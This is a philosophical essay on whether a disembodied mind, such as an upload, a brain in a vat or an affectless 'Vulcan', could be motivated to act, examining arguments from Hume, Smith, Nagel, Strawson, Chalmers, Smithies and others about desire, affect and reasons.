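# Would a disembodied mind have any motivation to act? Emotion, reward chemistry and drives

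## The claim and the terms it depends on

Motivation is whatever moves a mind to do one thing rather than another, or to act at all. In humans it looks inseparable from the body. Hunger sends people to the kitchen, fear gets them out of a burning building, and illness can leave them unwilling to do anything. A disembodied mind, meaning a conscious mind without a body, would not need to eat or escape a fire. Many people conclude that, without hormones or feelings, it would have no motivation to act.

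Versions of this claim come up in discussions of uploading, the hypothetical copying of a human mind into a computer. In *Uploads*, Bradbury (1999) was answering a correspondent on an internet forum who had insisted that hormones and neurotransmitters (the chemicals nerve cells use to signal to each other) are "essential to mental focus, motivation and action". In *Would human uploads have emotions?*, a mailing list post, BillK (2024) similarly argued that an upload would need to run its own copy of the endocrine system, the glands that release hormones, to have emotions, and that it would have no use for one without a body to protect. The physicist Sean Carroll said on his podcast that a computer that has been switched on "doesn't feel the need to do anything". His guest Antonio Damasio, the neuroscientist best known for arguing that decisions depend on emotion, agreed.

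Depression lends the idea some support. *Depression and Motivation*, a philosophical paper, treats both the loss of motivation to act and changes in bodily feelings and capacities as central to the illness. Because these occur together, a causal link is plausible, but their co-occurrence does not establish whether one causes the other.

Laid out as an argument, the claim has four premises.

1. To act on purpose, a mind must favour some outcomes over others.
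2. Favouring an outcome requires affect, which is experience that is pleasant or unpleasant, including moods, pains and felt emotions.
3. Affect requires a body or reward chemistry, the brain's signalling chemicals for reward, chiefly dopamine and the brain's own opioids.
4. A disembodied mind has neither.

So a disembodied mind would have no motivation to act.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, at least for action done on purpose (a tic or a twitch needs no favoured outcome). But people who share the intuition disagree about the premises. BillK thought uploads would not sit idle, because "much superior reasoning" would take over the work that emotions used to do. In effect, he denied that favouring an outcome requires affect. Bradbury objected to the premise about chemistry. He replied that a hormone matters because of the information it carries, and that a computer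 could carry the same information in another form.

### Three meals

The terms in the argument are easy to confuse, and an ordinary example helps separate them. Suppose a man eats on three occasions. On Monday he has missed lunch and eats because he is hungry. On Tuesday he is full but eats a slice of cake because it is delicious. On Wednesday he is ill, has no appetite and can taste nothing, but he eats a bowl of soup because his doctor has told him he will not regain his strength otherwise.

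A drive is a push to act that grows with an unmet need, such as the need for food. Damasio and Carvalho (2013) describe hunger as a response to falling blood sugar, which the brain detects through interoception, its continuous sensing of the body's internal state. The fall makes saliva flow, the gut move and the animal look for food. Once the animal has eaten, the brain detects the new level and stops these responses. This process helps maintain homeostasis, which means keeping bodily variables such as temperature and blood sugar within the range that life needs. Damasio and Carvalho add that the body can correct many such disturbances without conscious experience, so a drive is distinct from the unpleasant feeling of hunger, even though the two usually occur together.

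Tuesday's cake involves affect with no unmet need behind it. The man eats because eating is pleasant.

Wednesday's soup is the difficult case, because he eats it without feeling hunger or expecting enjoyment. The soup will help him recover, which gives him a normative reason to eat it, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of an action whether or not it moves anyone. If he had pushed the bowl away, he would still have had that reason but lacked the motivation.

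A desire is a state that disposes a mind to bring something about. Philosophers disagree over whether it must also involve feeling, and whether the man desires the soup depends on the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. On that theory he desires the soup, or at least the recovery, however he feels about it. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a similar account, which identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action rather than by any particular feeling. A rival theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be the case, and displeasure in its seeming not to be. On this theory, the man desires recovery only if the prospect of it pleases him or the prospect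 of staying ill bothers him.

Other theories identify desire with seeing something as good, with having one's attention keep returning to the reasons for it, or with a certain kind of learning from reward. On the last theory, a creature that can neither move nor feel could still have desires.

Most of the dispute over premise 2 is about what happens in the mind of the man with the soup. Anyone who thinks that favouring requires affect has to say that he feels some, perhaps a dread of getting worse or a faint relief at the thought of being well. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), proposes a mechanism that would produce it. When people consider doing something, they imagine the outcome, and valuation networks in the brain respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. That response becomes part of how they represent the outcome, so on his account pleasure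 is part of desire. His book *Explaining our Actions* extends this account to every decision, with pleasure and displeasure as the common currency for comparing options.

This supports premise 2 only if the pleasure that influences decisions must be felt, because affect in the premise means experience. Carruthers also holds that pleasure can be unconscious, and his example is the reward signal that sugar and fat send from the gut to the deeper parts of the brain. If unfelt pleasure can influence a decision, Carruthers could be right about how people decide and a mind might still favour outcomes without feeling anything.

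In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri doubts that conscious feeling is what drives action even in people. He describes an "intuitive theory of motivation" in which a bodily signal produces a feeling of inner pressure, and that feeling produces the action. He challenges this theory with the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A hungry worm becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food, much as a hungry person becomes more willing to go out in the cold, yet it is hard to believe that the worm feels anything like the person's motivation. Suri suggests that in humans, too, the feeling and the action may both come from some deeper process. He is right to be cautious, because the example shows that need can regulate behaviour in a very simple nervous system, but not that feeling has no effect in a complicated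 one.

Two more terms, "emotion" and "feeling", need defining because scientists use them in conflicting ways. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* cites a review that collected 92 definitions of emotion, along with nine statements from sceptics. Damasio distinguishes the terms clearly. An emotion is a pattern of changes in the body and brain, and a feeling is the experience of that pattern. In *Feeling Our Emotions*, an interview with Lenzen, he gives the example of fear. The heart races, the mouth dries, the skin turns pale and the muscles contract automatically, and the person feels afraid only when the brain registers these changes. So if the doctor's warning frightens our patient, his quickened pulse is part of the emotion and his dread is the feeling. Felt hunger and thirst are also feelings, though they come from drives rather than emotions. The order of events matters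 for premise 3 because, if feelings are experiences of the body's condition, it is natural to suspect that a mind with no body would have none.

### Two meanings of "no reason to act"

"It would have no reason to do anything" can mean that nothing would move the mind to act or that nothing would justify its acting. Either could be true without the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which move someone to act. Its example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for introducing it, and may also be the reason that moves her. But a corrupt minister might introduce the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which would motivate her without justifying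 her decision as minister. The reduction in child obesity would still be a normative reason for the tax even if she never considered it.

The four premises concern only what would move a disembodied mind. To conclude that nothing would be *worth* its doing, we need a further premise that ties normative reasons to what the mind wants or feels. Some philosophers accept such a premise as part of a desire-based theory, on which a fact gives you a reason to act when it helps explain why acting would achieve something you desire. A mind with no desires would then have neither motivating nor normative reasons. Value-based theories require only that the end be good, so they can allow that a disembodied mind that could prevent a stranger's death by passing on a warning has an excellent reason to do so, even if it is wholly indifferent.

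Papineau and Gentzler (2006) each answered a reader who asked what would happen to morality if a virus destroyed everyone's capacity for emotion but left their reasoning intact. Papineau thought people would still judge cheating to be wrong but would probably no longer have any motivation to avoid it. He noted that some philosophers regard moral judgement as itself a kind of motivation, and they would say that the judgements would disappear too. Gentzler pointed out that the virus might change what is right as well as what people feel moved to do. If morality is a matter of producing pleasure and preventing pain, then what is right depends heavily on what people's emotional attachments make them enjoy and suffer.

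### Three kinds of disembodied mind

The effect of losing the body depends on where the machinery of motivation is, and much of it is inside the skull. The brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, receives signals from the organs, many of them through the vagus nerve, and forms the first complete maps of the body's state. The midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, contains the cells that supply much of the brain's dopamine. The basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain, receive much of that dopamine and help select and start actions. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, helps with planning and weighing options. The insula, a fold of cortex hidden at the side of the brain, holds a more detailed map of the body. *Beyond the computational-representational brain* describes the front of the insula as a place where bodily drives combine with reward signals.

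A brain could be cut off from bodily signals but otherwise intact, like the philosophers' brain in a vat, which is kept alive outside the body and fed artificial signals. It would have no body, but it would still have its midbrain and its dopamine. Premise 4, that a disembodied mind has neither a body nor reward chemistry, is therefore only half true of it. To cover this case, the argument would need a stronger claim than premise 3, that affect requires signals from a body and reward chemistry alone is not enough. The everyday phrase "no hormones" obscures the difference between lacking a body and lacking reward chemistry, because glands elsewhere in the body make adrenaline and cortisol, while the brain makes its own dopamine.

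A brain can also lose its reward chemistry, but the truth of premise 4 depends on whether someone has removed the chemicals or taken control of them. If the chemicals are gone, premise 4 is true as it stands. If a technician dispenses them, the brain still has reward chemistry, so premise 4 is literally false. But their release no longer depends on anything the brain needs or does, and it is unclear what such a brain would be moved to do.

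A mind with no biology has neither glands nor dopamine, so premise 4 is trivially true of it. The argument then depends on whether something else could serve the same function. Bradbury imagined uploads at three levels of detail: a simulation of every atom in the brain, a simulation of its genes and proteins, and a much simpler simulation that passes around packets of information, including a "hormone packet" that records a concentration. He thought all three would still need the inputs a body normally gives a brain, such as glucose, heart rate and temperature, or simulated equivalents. Whether a simulated hormone could support affect, or only the behaviour that goes with it, is a question about premise 3.

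In premise 3, "body" means a living body, with an internal condition that can go well or badly and signals that report on it. If any physical host counted as a body, a computer running a mind would be that mind's body, and premise 4 would be false of everything. Disembodied minds would then be impossible because every mind runs on something physical, but only by definition. McKeown and Lawrence take opposite sides in *Does a Mind Need a Body?* (2021) but agree on a surprising amount. Both accept that a mind must have some physical basis. McKeown is willing to stretch the word "body" to cover very unfamiliar kinds of host, while Lawrence thinks the particular host matters little, since a vat's wires and fluids could deliver inputs just as eyes and nerves do.

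### Acting without limbs

A brain in a vat has no limbs to move, so if acting meant moving limbs, the claim would be true of it for a reason that has nothing to do with motivation. But people also act mentally. In *Mental Action* (2021), the philosopher Antonia Peacocke gives the examples of adding 67 and 78, recalling your last birthday party, imagining your room with the furniture moved, and attending to your breath. She contrasts these with events that merely happen in a mind, such as feeling a tickle, having a song stuck in your head or falling asleep. In a mental action, you have an idea of what you are trying to do, and you use it to guide what happens. For example, someone silently reciting a poem notices a wrong word and goes back. The attempt can also succeed or fail by the standard of what you intended, which is one way to understand the first premise, that acting on purpose involves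 favouring some outcomes over others.

Philosophers disagree about how much of thinking is something people do. Galen Strawson has argued that people at most set their minds to a topic and wait for something to come. Brent (2018) thinks they do more than that. He counts six types of mental action in a single exercise of attention, including introducing a focus, holding it, noticing when it has slipped and shifting it elsewhere. Carruthers, in *Mental actions* (2025), thinks that even each step in a daydream is an action, because attention moves when unconscious processes rate some new thought as more relevant to the person's concerns. But he denies that decisions are actions. His evidence comes from experiments in which people watch a field of moving dots and press one key for rightward motion and another for leftward. Activity builds up in two competing groups of neurons, the first to reach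 a threshold determines the decision, and nobody controls when that happens. This task is a narrow basis for a view of decisions in general, which include choosing a career.

Even on Strawson's minimal version, a disembodied mind could still set itself to think about one topic rather than another. And if Carruthers is right about daydreams, a mind that merely drifted from thought to thought would already be ranking those thoughts by its concerns. The claim must therefore be that a mind without limbs would not direct its attention, imagine anything on purpose, or choose to think about its childhood rather than a sum.

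## Can reasoning alone move a mind to act?

A thirty-year-old woman pays a tenth of her wages into a pension. She feels no urge to do it. Old age seems remote, she would enjoy spending the money this month, and she fills in the form in much the same mood as when she does a sum. If someone asked her why, she would say that she will be old one day and will need something to live on.

According to premise 1, she must favour some outcomes over others to do this on purpose, and she clearly prefers a comfortable old age to a poor one. It is harder to say where that preference comes from. If it comes from reasoning alone, applied to facts about age and money, then a mind without a body could form it too, as long as it could think. If it depends on something else, a disembodied mind might lack that thing however well it reasoned.

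### Hume and the calm passions

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that reason alone cannot make us favour one outcome over another. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he divided reasoning into two kinds. One deals with relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, and the other with causes and effects. Arithmetic by itself moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debts. Reasoning about causes shows us what leads to what, but if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning how they are connected will not make us care about either. The woman can calculate what her payments will be worth in forty years, and she can learn that few people of eighty earn a wage. On Hume's view, these conclusions affect what she does only because she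 already cares how she will live at eighty. He would call that caring a passion, a word he used for desires and aversions as well as for emotions like anger.

Hume inferred that reason cannot resist a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and if reason could supply one, it could also move us on its own. This is why he wrote that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions". He also thought that a passion cannot be mistaken as a belief can, because it does not represent anything. We can call it unreasonable only when it rests on a false judgement, such as a belief in something that does not exist or in a method that will not work. So if the woman's brother spends everything he earns, knowing that he will be poor at eighty, he has made no error of reasoning.

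The obvious difficulty is that the woman does not seem to feel any passion. Hume's answer was that some passions are calm, such as benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good. We know these passions more by their effects than by how they feel, and people mistake them for reasoning because both cause little disturbance in the mind. Hume thought that when someone resists a temptation, a calm passion has overcome a violent one, even though it looks as if reason has overcome passion. He took such cases to show that people do not always act on whatever makes them most uneasy at the time.

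This only partly supports the idea that a disembodied mind could be motivated. Hume thought calm passions produce little emotion, but still some. He also usually traced desire to pleasure and pain, and in *Of liberty and necessity*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, he listed desire and aversion among the impressions that arise immediately from them. He showed that a motive can be strong while the feeling is faint, which leaves open whether a motive could exist with no feeling at all.

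### Two directions of fit

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, the philosopher Michael Smith (1987) gave Hume's view a modern form that leaves feelings out. His argument relies on beliefs and desires having different "directions of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire inclines a person to make the world fit it. Suppose the woman believes that her pension holds $20,000, and then reads a statement showing $12,000. She will normally give up the belief. If she instead *wants* it to hold $20,000, she will still want this after reading the statement, and will be inclined to pay in more. Smith argued that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state which the world must fit, and that any such state is a desire, so nobody acts for a reason without a desire.

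According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith shares the view that desires are dispositions to act, so the woman with the pension has the relevant desire whatever she feels. A mind without affect could also have such a desire.

According to the notes, the theory could also become trivial. If we count anything that gets a person to act as a desire, then every action has a desire behind it by definition, and we have learned nothing about what moves people. Sobel and Copp raise a different worry, about how Smith distinguishes beliefs from desires. His test is whether a state tends to survive a perception that things are otherwise, but the original idea was that beliefs and desires depend differently on the facts, and perceptions can differ from the facts. Someone who sees a straight stick as bent because it is half under water still believes it is straight, and that belief does not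 become a desire by surviving the perception.

*The Motivating Power of the A Priori Obvious* (2018) challenges the last step of Smith's argument. It considers the suggestion that having a goal means being in a state that demands that the world conform to it. The woman's belief that she *must* provide for her old age seems to be such a state, so the belief itself might be the goal. Smith answers that beliefs by their nature do not play the right role in producing action. But the two sides disagree about whether a belief about what one must do can play that role, and a definition of belief will not settle the disagreement.

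Neil Sinhababu, another defender of Hume, relies less on definitions. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), he argues that the theory gives the simplest explanation of how people deliberate. He holds that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state. He also holds that reasoning can change what someone desires only if it starts partly from another desire.

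Duty is a hard case for Sinhababu. He imagines a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers in the morning and turns down a party so he can mark them. The teacher feels a strong pull towards the party and hardly any towards the papers, and he would say he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Some of Hume's critics concluded that recognising an obligation can move people by itself. Sinhababu proposes instead that the teacher has an aversion to breaking his promise. Aversions feel different from other desires because they come with anxiety and relief rather than disappointment and delight. The teacher's aversion stays calm because a reliable person rarely pictures himself breaking a promise.

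Sinhababu imagines being offered $100 for his family if he jumps from a fourth-story window. He would refuse out of a calm desire to stay alive, without imagining the fall. If a billionaire instead offered to give $100 million to Doctors Without Borders, Sinhababu would have to think about it, and picturing himself hitting the ground would make his aversion violent. The woman's attitude to her pension could work the same way. She might feel nothing about poverty in old age until she visits an aunt who cannot afford to heat her flat.

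Sinhababu points out that every theory of motivation needs aversions, if only to explain why a man surrounded by bees moves away. If aversions also explain duty, we need not suppose that moral beliefs can motivate on their own. This is a good argument about people, but Sinhababu limits it to them and says he does not think the Humean theory is a necessary truth. The argument therefore has some bearing on a human brain in a vat but very little on a mind with no biology. He also holds that desires cause pleasure when they seem more likely to be satisfied, so his account ties desire to affect.

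### Desires that come from reasoning

Immanuel Kant took the opposite view. According to Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel*, Kant seems to have thought that a genuine moral fact must move any rational being who becomes aware of it, whatever that being wants. Suppose the woman saves for her pension because her children would otherwise have to support her, and she thinks it would be wrong to impose that on them. Hume would say that this thought moves her only if she cares about her children or about doing right, while Kant would say that seeing it would be wrong can be enough.

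Pigden tests the idea that reasoning alone can motivate action by imagining a rational mantis from Mars who likes to eat human brains. A Kantian has to say that knowing it is wrong to eat Pigden's brain could stop her, even if she has no desire to consider his interests or to do the right thing. If the Kantian is right, a disembodied mind that could reason would have at least one source of motivation that does not depend on a body.

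In *The possibility of altruism*, Thomas Nagel (1970) developed a similar position using prudence, which is closer to the original pension case. He argued that reason requires people to consider their future interests because the present is merely one time among others. The woman will be as real at eighty as she is at thirty, and once she grasps this, her future need can move her to act without any present desire.

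A Humean will say that she must want to be comfortable at eighty, or she would not save. Nagel agreed that she wants it, but he distinguished desires that deliberation starts from, such as hunger, from "motivated" desires, which people arrive at by deliberating. If the thought of her future need moves her to save, it follows that she wants to meet that need. But saying that she wants to may just be another way of saying that the thought moved her, and the want need not be a separate cause. Philippa Foot took up the argument with the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. We can say that he wants to avoid hunger, but in her view this describes only the direction of his motivation.

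Pigden thinks this passage has misled many eminent philosophers. Even if it is true by definition that anyone who saves for the sake of her old age wants to be secure in it, that desire may still help cause her to save. It is also true by definition that every son has had parents, and his parents still caused him to exist.

Pigden is right that Nagel's inference fails, but Nagel's conclusion could still be true. Pigden accepts that someone could *conceivably* act on a belief without a corresponding desire, because he takes a desire to be the basis of a family of dispositions to use any means that would bring about the outcome and to want obstacles removed. We can imagine someone who pays into a pension because she believes it will support her in old age, but who would do nothing else to support herself. Pigden thinks this would be psychologically weird, and perhaps deeply irrational, but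 not contradictory. The woman in our example is more ordinary. She would move her money to a better fund if she heard of one, and she would protest if her employer cut its contributions. On Pigden's account she desires a secure old age, and we can establish this without asking what she feels.

Nagel and Hume would still disagree about where that desire came from. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) points to a position that Nagel described but did not adopt, that all motivation involves desire but desires do not come before reason. Smith held a similar view. Sinhababu explains in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008) that, for Smith, people examine their desires by trying to fit them into a more coherent and unified set. If the woman came to believe that she would want to save if she were fully rational, that belief could give her the desire to save, provided she was rational enough to respond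 to it. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects his original account of how reason can criticise what people want for its own sake, though he still hopes to find a better one in the nature of agency.

### Judging it best and not being moved

Suppose that at forty-five, after a bereavement, the woman stops paying into her pension. She still thinks saving is the best thing to do with the money, and she knows what will happen if she does not, but she cannot bring herself to care.

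The philosophers Michael Stocker and Alfred Mele used cases of listlessness like this one. Stocker pointed out that exhausted or despairing people can lose the will to pursue what they still see as good. Mele imagined a woman, depressed after her husband and children die in a plane crash, who still believes that she is morally required to help her sick uncle but has no motivation to do so. If such people are possible, judging an act to be best, or even required, does not guarantee any motivation to do it. Humeans explain these cases by saying that the person has kept the belief but lost the desire.

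A Kantian can reply that moral judgements move people to the extent that they are rational, and that a listless person is not fully rational. Smith defended a version of this view, on which anyone who believes she is morally required to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, calls this the "practicality requirement" and argues that Smith's defence of it fails. Pigden dislikes building the right motives into the definition of rationality, and compares the advantages of doing so to those of "theft over honest toil".

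His complaint is fair when the definition is used to declare callous people mistaken. A man who sees no reason to help others, and does not help them, may be consistent. The listless woman, however, believes she should be saving, so we can reasonably say that something has gone wrong between her judgement and her will, whichever theory of motivation we prefer.

Humeans may face a version of the same problem. In *What's special about humeanism*, Hubin (1999) reports Christine Korsgaard's argument that their theory has no special ability to connect reasons with motivation. Suppose the woman still longs for a comfortable old age and knows that saving is the only way to get it, yet the longing doesn't move her to take the form out of the drawer. A Humean must either deny that she really has the desire or admit that she has a reason that fails to move her. Hubin thinks Humeanism does connect reasons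 with motivation in a distinctive way, but that both sides have sometimes misunderstood the connection.

But the Kantian reply has a drawback. If a listless person can still draw correct conclusions about what to do, then acting on them also requires the capacity to be moved by them.

### The Tortoise and the rock

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why a better argument might not get her to act. The Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof in Euclid, that (A) things that are equal to the same are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He then challenges Achilles to make him accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down, and still does not accept Z. Achilles adds (D),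 that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise responds the same way. When Achilles protests that logic would "take you by the throat", the Tortoise has him write that down too. By the time the narrator returns, the notebook holds about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

Adding premises cannot help, because the Tortoise will not move from premises to a conclusion. The listless woman could resist in the same way. She agrees that saving is best, that people ought to do what is best, and that she therefore ought to save. She could agree to any number of further statements and still leave the form where it is.

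In the blog post *Created Already In Motion* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the regress to minds in general. He invents the word "fuzzle" and imagines a mind that believes there is a toddler on the train tracks and that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. The mind will do nothing unless it also has what he calls a dynamic, a process that sends whatever the mind believes to be fuzzle to the system that controls its actions. Adding the belief that acting on fuzzle beliefs is itself fuzzle will not help. Proving that minds with the dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it will not help either, unless the mind already tends to rewrite itself in response to such proofs. A rock has no such tendencies, so no argument will move it, and Yudkowsky concludes that a mind must be "created already in motion".

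One reader objected that the Tortoise could demand a second dynamic to run the first, then a third to run the second. The reply was that "dynamics don't say things; they do things". This seems right, because a process that is already running does not need another instruction to run, whereas a written rule has no effect until something follows it.

Both Hume's followers and Kant's can accept this. A Humean will call the woman's tendency to act on her conclusions a desire, and a Kantian will call it part of being rational. They can still disagree about whether every mind that reasons must have that tendency. Any mind that reasons must at least tend to draw conclusions, but that is not a tendency to favour one outcome over another. A mind could, for example, follow a proof about compound interest without caring whether anyone was rich or poor.

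A mind can also tend to act without having any good reason to. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on radios whenever he believes they are off. Something moves him, but it is hard to see what reason he has to do it. Another of Yudkowsky's readers similarly said of the regress that a mind has to start somewhere, but that this does not show it has started in the right place.

Premise 1 therefore stands, and the regress gives some support to the worry about disembodied minds. If losing its body also removed a mind's standing tendency to favour some outcomes over others, the mind could understand its situation completely and do nothing. But Smith, Pigden and Yudkowsky all describe that tendency by what it does, and their arguments don't require a mind to feel it or to have a body that produces it. Anyone who thinks only pleasure and displeasure can make a mind favour anything needs a separate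 argument for premise 2.

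## Conscious minds that feel neither pleasure nor pain

We can test premise 2, that favouring an outcome requires affect, by trying to imagine a mind that favours outcomes without it. In his book *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures called Aldebaranians, who have beliefs, sensations and thoughts but no affect. They also have what he called M states, which combine with their beliefs to make them move, much as thirst combines with knowing where the kitchen is. Suppose an Aldebaranian has an M state directed at being near water and believes there is a lake beyond the hill. It will walk over the hill, and anyone watching would say that it wanted to reach the lake.

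Strawson granted that some people would call M states desires. But according to the blog post *Galen got there first* (2005), Strawson thought that desire essentially involves a connection to affect.

Strawson also imagined the Weather Watchers, who want certain kinds of weather and have feelings about what they get. Unlike the Aldebaranians, who move as if with purpose but have no affect, they cannot act and have no tendency to. If a Weather Watcher can want sunshine, then desire cannot simply be a disposition to bring something about.

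The philosopher Neil Roughley agrees with Strawson about this in *Wanting and Affect* and gives human examples. Sports fans want their team to win without believing they can influence the score. A mother may want her child to apologise without being told to, in which case prompting the child would defeat the purpose.

But Strawson then concluded that affect is what makes something a desire. Roughley objects that Strawson gives no real argument for this, only his "sense" that creatures without affect should not count as desiring. Strawson had warned philosophers who treated action as essential to desire not to generalise from the human case. But humans usually try to get what they want and are usually pleased to get it, and Roughley sees no reason to treat the pleasure as more essential than the trying.

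He also considers several definitions of desire based on pleasure or discomfort, and finds exceptions to each. John Locke thought that wanting something was a kind of uneasiness at its absence. This fits hunger, but a woman deciding what to do on the first morning of her holiday does not check herself for discomfort. People can also want things without expecting pleasure from them. They want their children to do well after their own deaths, and a man may want to take cold showers for his health while expecting to hate them. Someone might want to go to a concert because a friend recommended it, but not enjoy the thought of it because she knows too little about it to imagine it. Finally, being disposed to enjoy something is not the same as wanting it, since a person may be disposed to enjoy foods she has never heard of and have no motivation to eat them.

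These examples show that a desire need not come with its own pleasure, but not that a mind could have desires without any pleasure at all, because the man in the cold shower may be looking forward to feeling healthy.

Roughley himself proposes that wanting something means having an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case". He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure too, but still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. He admits that we might not call this wanting in the everyday sense. It is also doubtful that they favour anything. If one changed its standard from sun to rain, it would record successes on different days, but nothing else in its life would change. An Aldebaranian with an M state for sunshine, by contrast, would look for sunshine.

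### Vulcans

Strawson does not say what the Aldebaranians think they are doing when they walk to the lake. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines creatures who know exactly what they are doing and why. He uses them to argue that a being could matter morally for its own sake without being able to suffer or enjoy anything. He calls them philosophical Vulcans, after the aliens in *Star Trek*. Unlike the television Vulcans, who control their emotions but still have some, his have no affect at all. He knows of no human like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings.

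On Chalmers's account, a Vulcan astronomer could get up at two in the morning to photograph a comet because she judges that advancing science is important and believes the photograph will help. The comet does not excite her, the cold does not bother her, and she will feel no satisfaction if the picture is sharp. Vulcans won't eat good food just to enjoy it, but they may try to help the people around them and even look after their own interests.

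He thinks these motives count as desires, and uses a distinction that Melinda Vadas drew in 1984 between affective and non-affective desires. Wanting a fine meal because you will enjoy it is an affective desire, while wanting to advance science because you judge it important can be non-affective. Vulcans have only non-affective desires.

Chalmers also says that people do many mundane things without feeling anything about them. This is weak evidence, because faint feelings are easy to miss. A man who feels nothing as he takes out the bins might still have felt uneasy if he had forgotten them.

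Kant, surprisingly, seems to have doubted that Vulcans could be motivated. In a passage from his *Lectures on Metaphysics* that Chalmers quotes, Kant imagined taking the capacity for pleasure and displeasure away from all rational beings while increasing their knowledge without limit. He said they would "cognize all objects without being moved by them". This is hard to reconcile with the view that a moral fact must move any rational being aware of it. It is also more an assertion than an argument, because the reason he gave, that these beings would lack the capacity to be affected by objects, is close to what he needed to show.

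Another objection is that the astronomer is impossible because thought always involves some affect. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd gives the examples of mental effort, curiosity and the sense that something is easy to process. He believes human thought is full of such feelings, but that it would be hard to show that every possible mind must have them. Chalmers adds that many perceptions and thoughts seem neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and that if affect can be positive or negative, there should be a neutral point.

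*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post inspired by one of Chalmers's talks, raises a harder problem. It doubts that a being without affect could have the concept of being wonderful. If so, perhaps such a being would also lack the concept of importance, on which the astronomer's motivation depends. She could still learn which things other people call important, but that would not motivate her, just as learning that roses are fragrant will not make someone born without a sense of smell stop to sniff them.

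She might manage with a thinner concept, such as what she has most reason to do. She would also need a standing tendency to act on her conclusions, which the listless woman with the pension had lost. Chalmers can imagine Vulcans with that tendency, since it does not obviously require feeling.

### Radioman

In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, the philosopher Declan Smithies thinks that a Vulcan could have motivation but no desires, and that nothing could justify what she did. He builds on Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios, whom he calls Radioman. Radioman acts intentionally, pressing a button because he believes it will turn on the radio. He would leave it alone if he thought it was wired to explosives. But he doesn't want music or news, gets no pleasure from turning the radio on, and isn't bothered by a silent radio.

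According to Smithies, if you want something for its own sake, you have at least some reason to pursue it. Someone who wants gin rather than vodka has a reason to order gin, unless she has evidence that the bartender has mixed it with petrol. Radioman is disposed to turn on radios, but he has no reason to, even when he would lose nothing by it. So he cannot really desire to turn them on, and a disposition to bring something about is not enough for desire. He lacks a tendency to *feel* attracted to turning them on. Smithies thinks this feeling would represent turning them on as good and so give him a reason to do it. For example, he says that feeling like doing a handstand is a perfectly good reason to do one.

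The astronomer has no such feelings about comets, so on this view nothing justifies her getting up. The natural reply is that, unlike Radioman, she thinks what she is doing is worthwhile. Quinn held that Radioman would need the thought that his behaviour led to something good. Smithies argues that such beliefs are not necessary, because children and animals can act rationally on their desires without any beliefs about value. He also thinks they are not sufficient, because an unjustified belief cannot justify an action, and a justified one only passes on the justification it gets from something else.

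Chalmers replies that the last argument would cause just as much trouble for mathematics. If every justified belief needs support from outside the domain of belief, so do our beliefs about numbers. Philosophers' familiar answers are that some beliefs might need no further support, some might rest on intuition, and others might support one another. He thinks all these answers work just as well for beliefs about value. He also thinks that Radioman does want to turn on radios and has some reason to, though not an especially good one.

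The comparison with mathematics is a good answer to the regress, but Smithies could still ask where a Vulcan's intuitions about value would come from. People learn that agony is bad partly by being in pain. It is unclear how a creature that had never felt anything would come to see that agony matters more than the colour of a wall. Smithies's own proposal has a similar weakness. If Radioman began to feel attracted to turning on radios in empty houses, he would then have a reason to do it, on Smithies's view. Yet his behaviour seems as pointless as before, and merely harder for him to resist.

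The philosopher David DeGrazia, whom Shepherd discusses, raises a related objection. He imagines angels who have no feelings but do certain things simply because they are right. He doubts that they have anything at stake, since they do not care emotionally whether they succeed. Chalmers accepts that someone could define caring so that it requires emotion, but he thinks that Vulcans who organise their lives around their goals still value those goals.

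Most importantly for premise 2, Smithies concedes that Vulcans may be motivated to advance science, build families or make money. He denies only that these motives are desires or that they justify anything. His argument therefore supports the claim that nothing would be worth doing for a Vulcan, which is different from the claim that nothing would motivate her. If the astronomer gets out of bed to photograph the comet and would otherwise stay there, she favours photographing it, whether or not we call her motive a desire.

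Other attempts to settle the matter by defining desire have the same problem. In *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, Mogensen also holds that desire requires affect. A reader objected that this excludes much of what we would recognise as our own desires, including our goals, judgements about what is best for us and emotionally detached moral judgements. These might still move us even if we don't call them desires.

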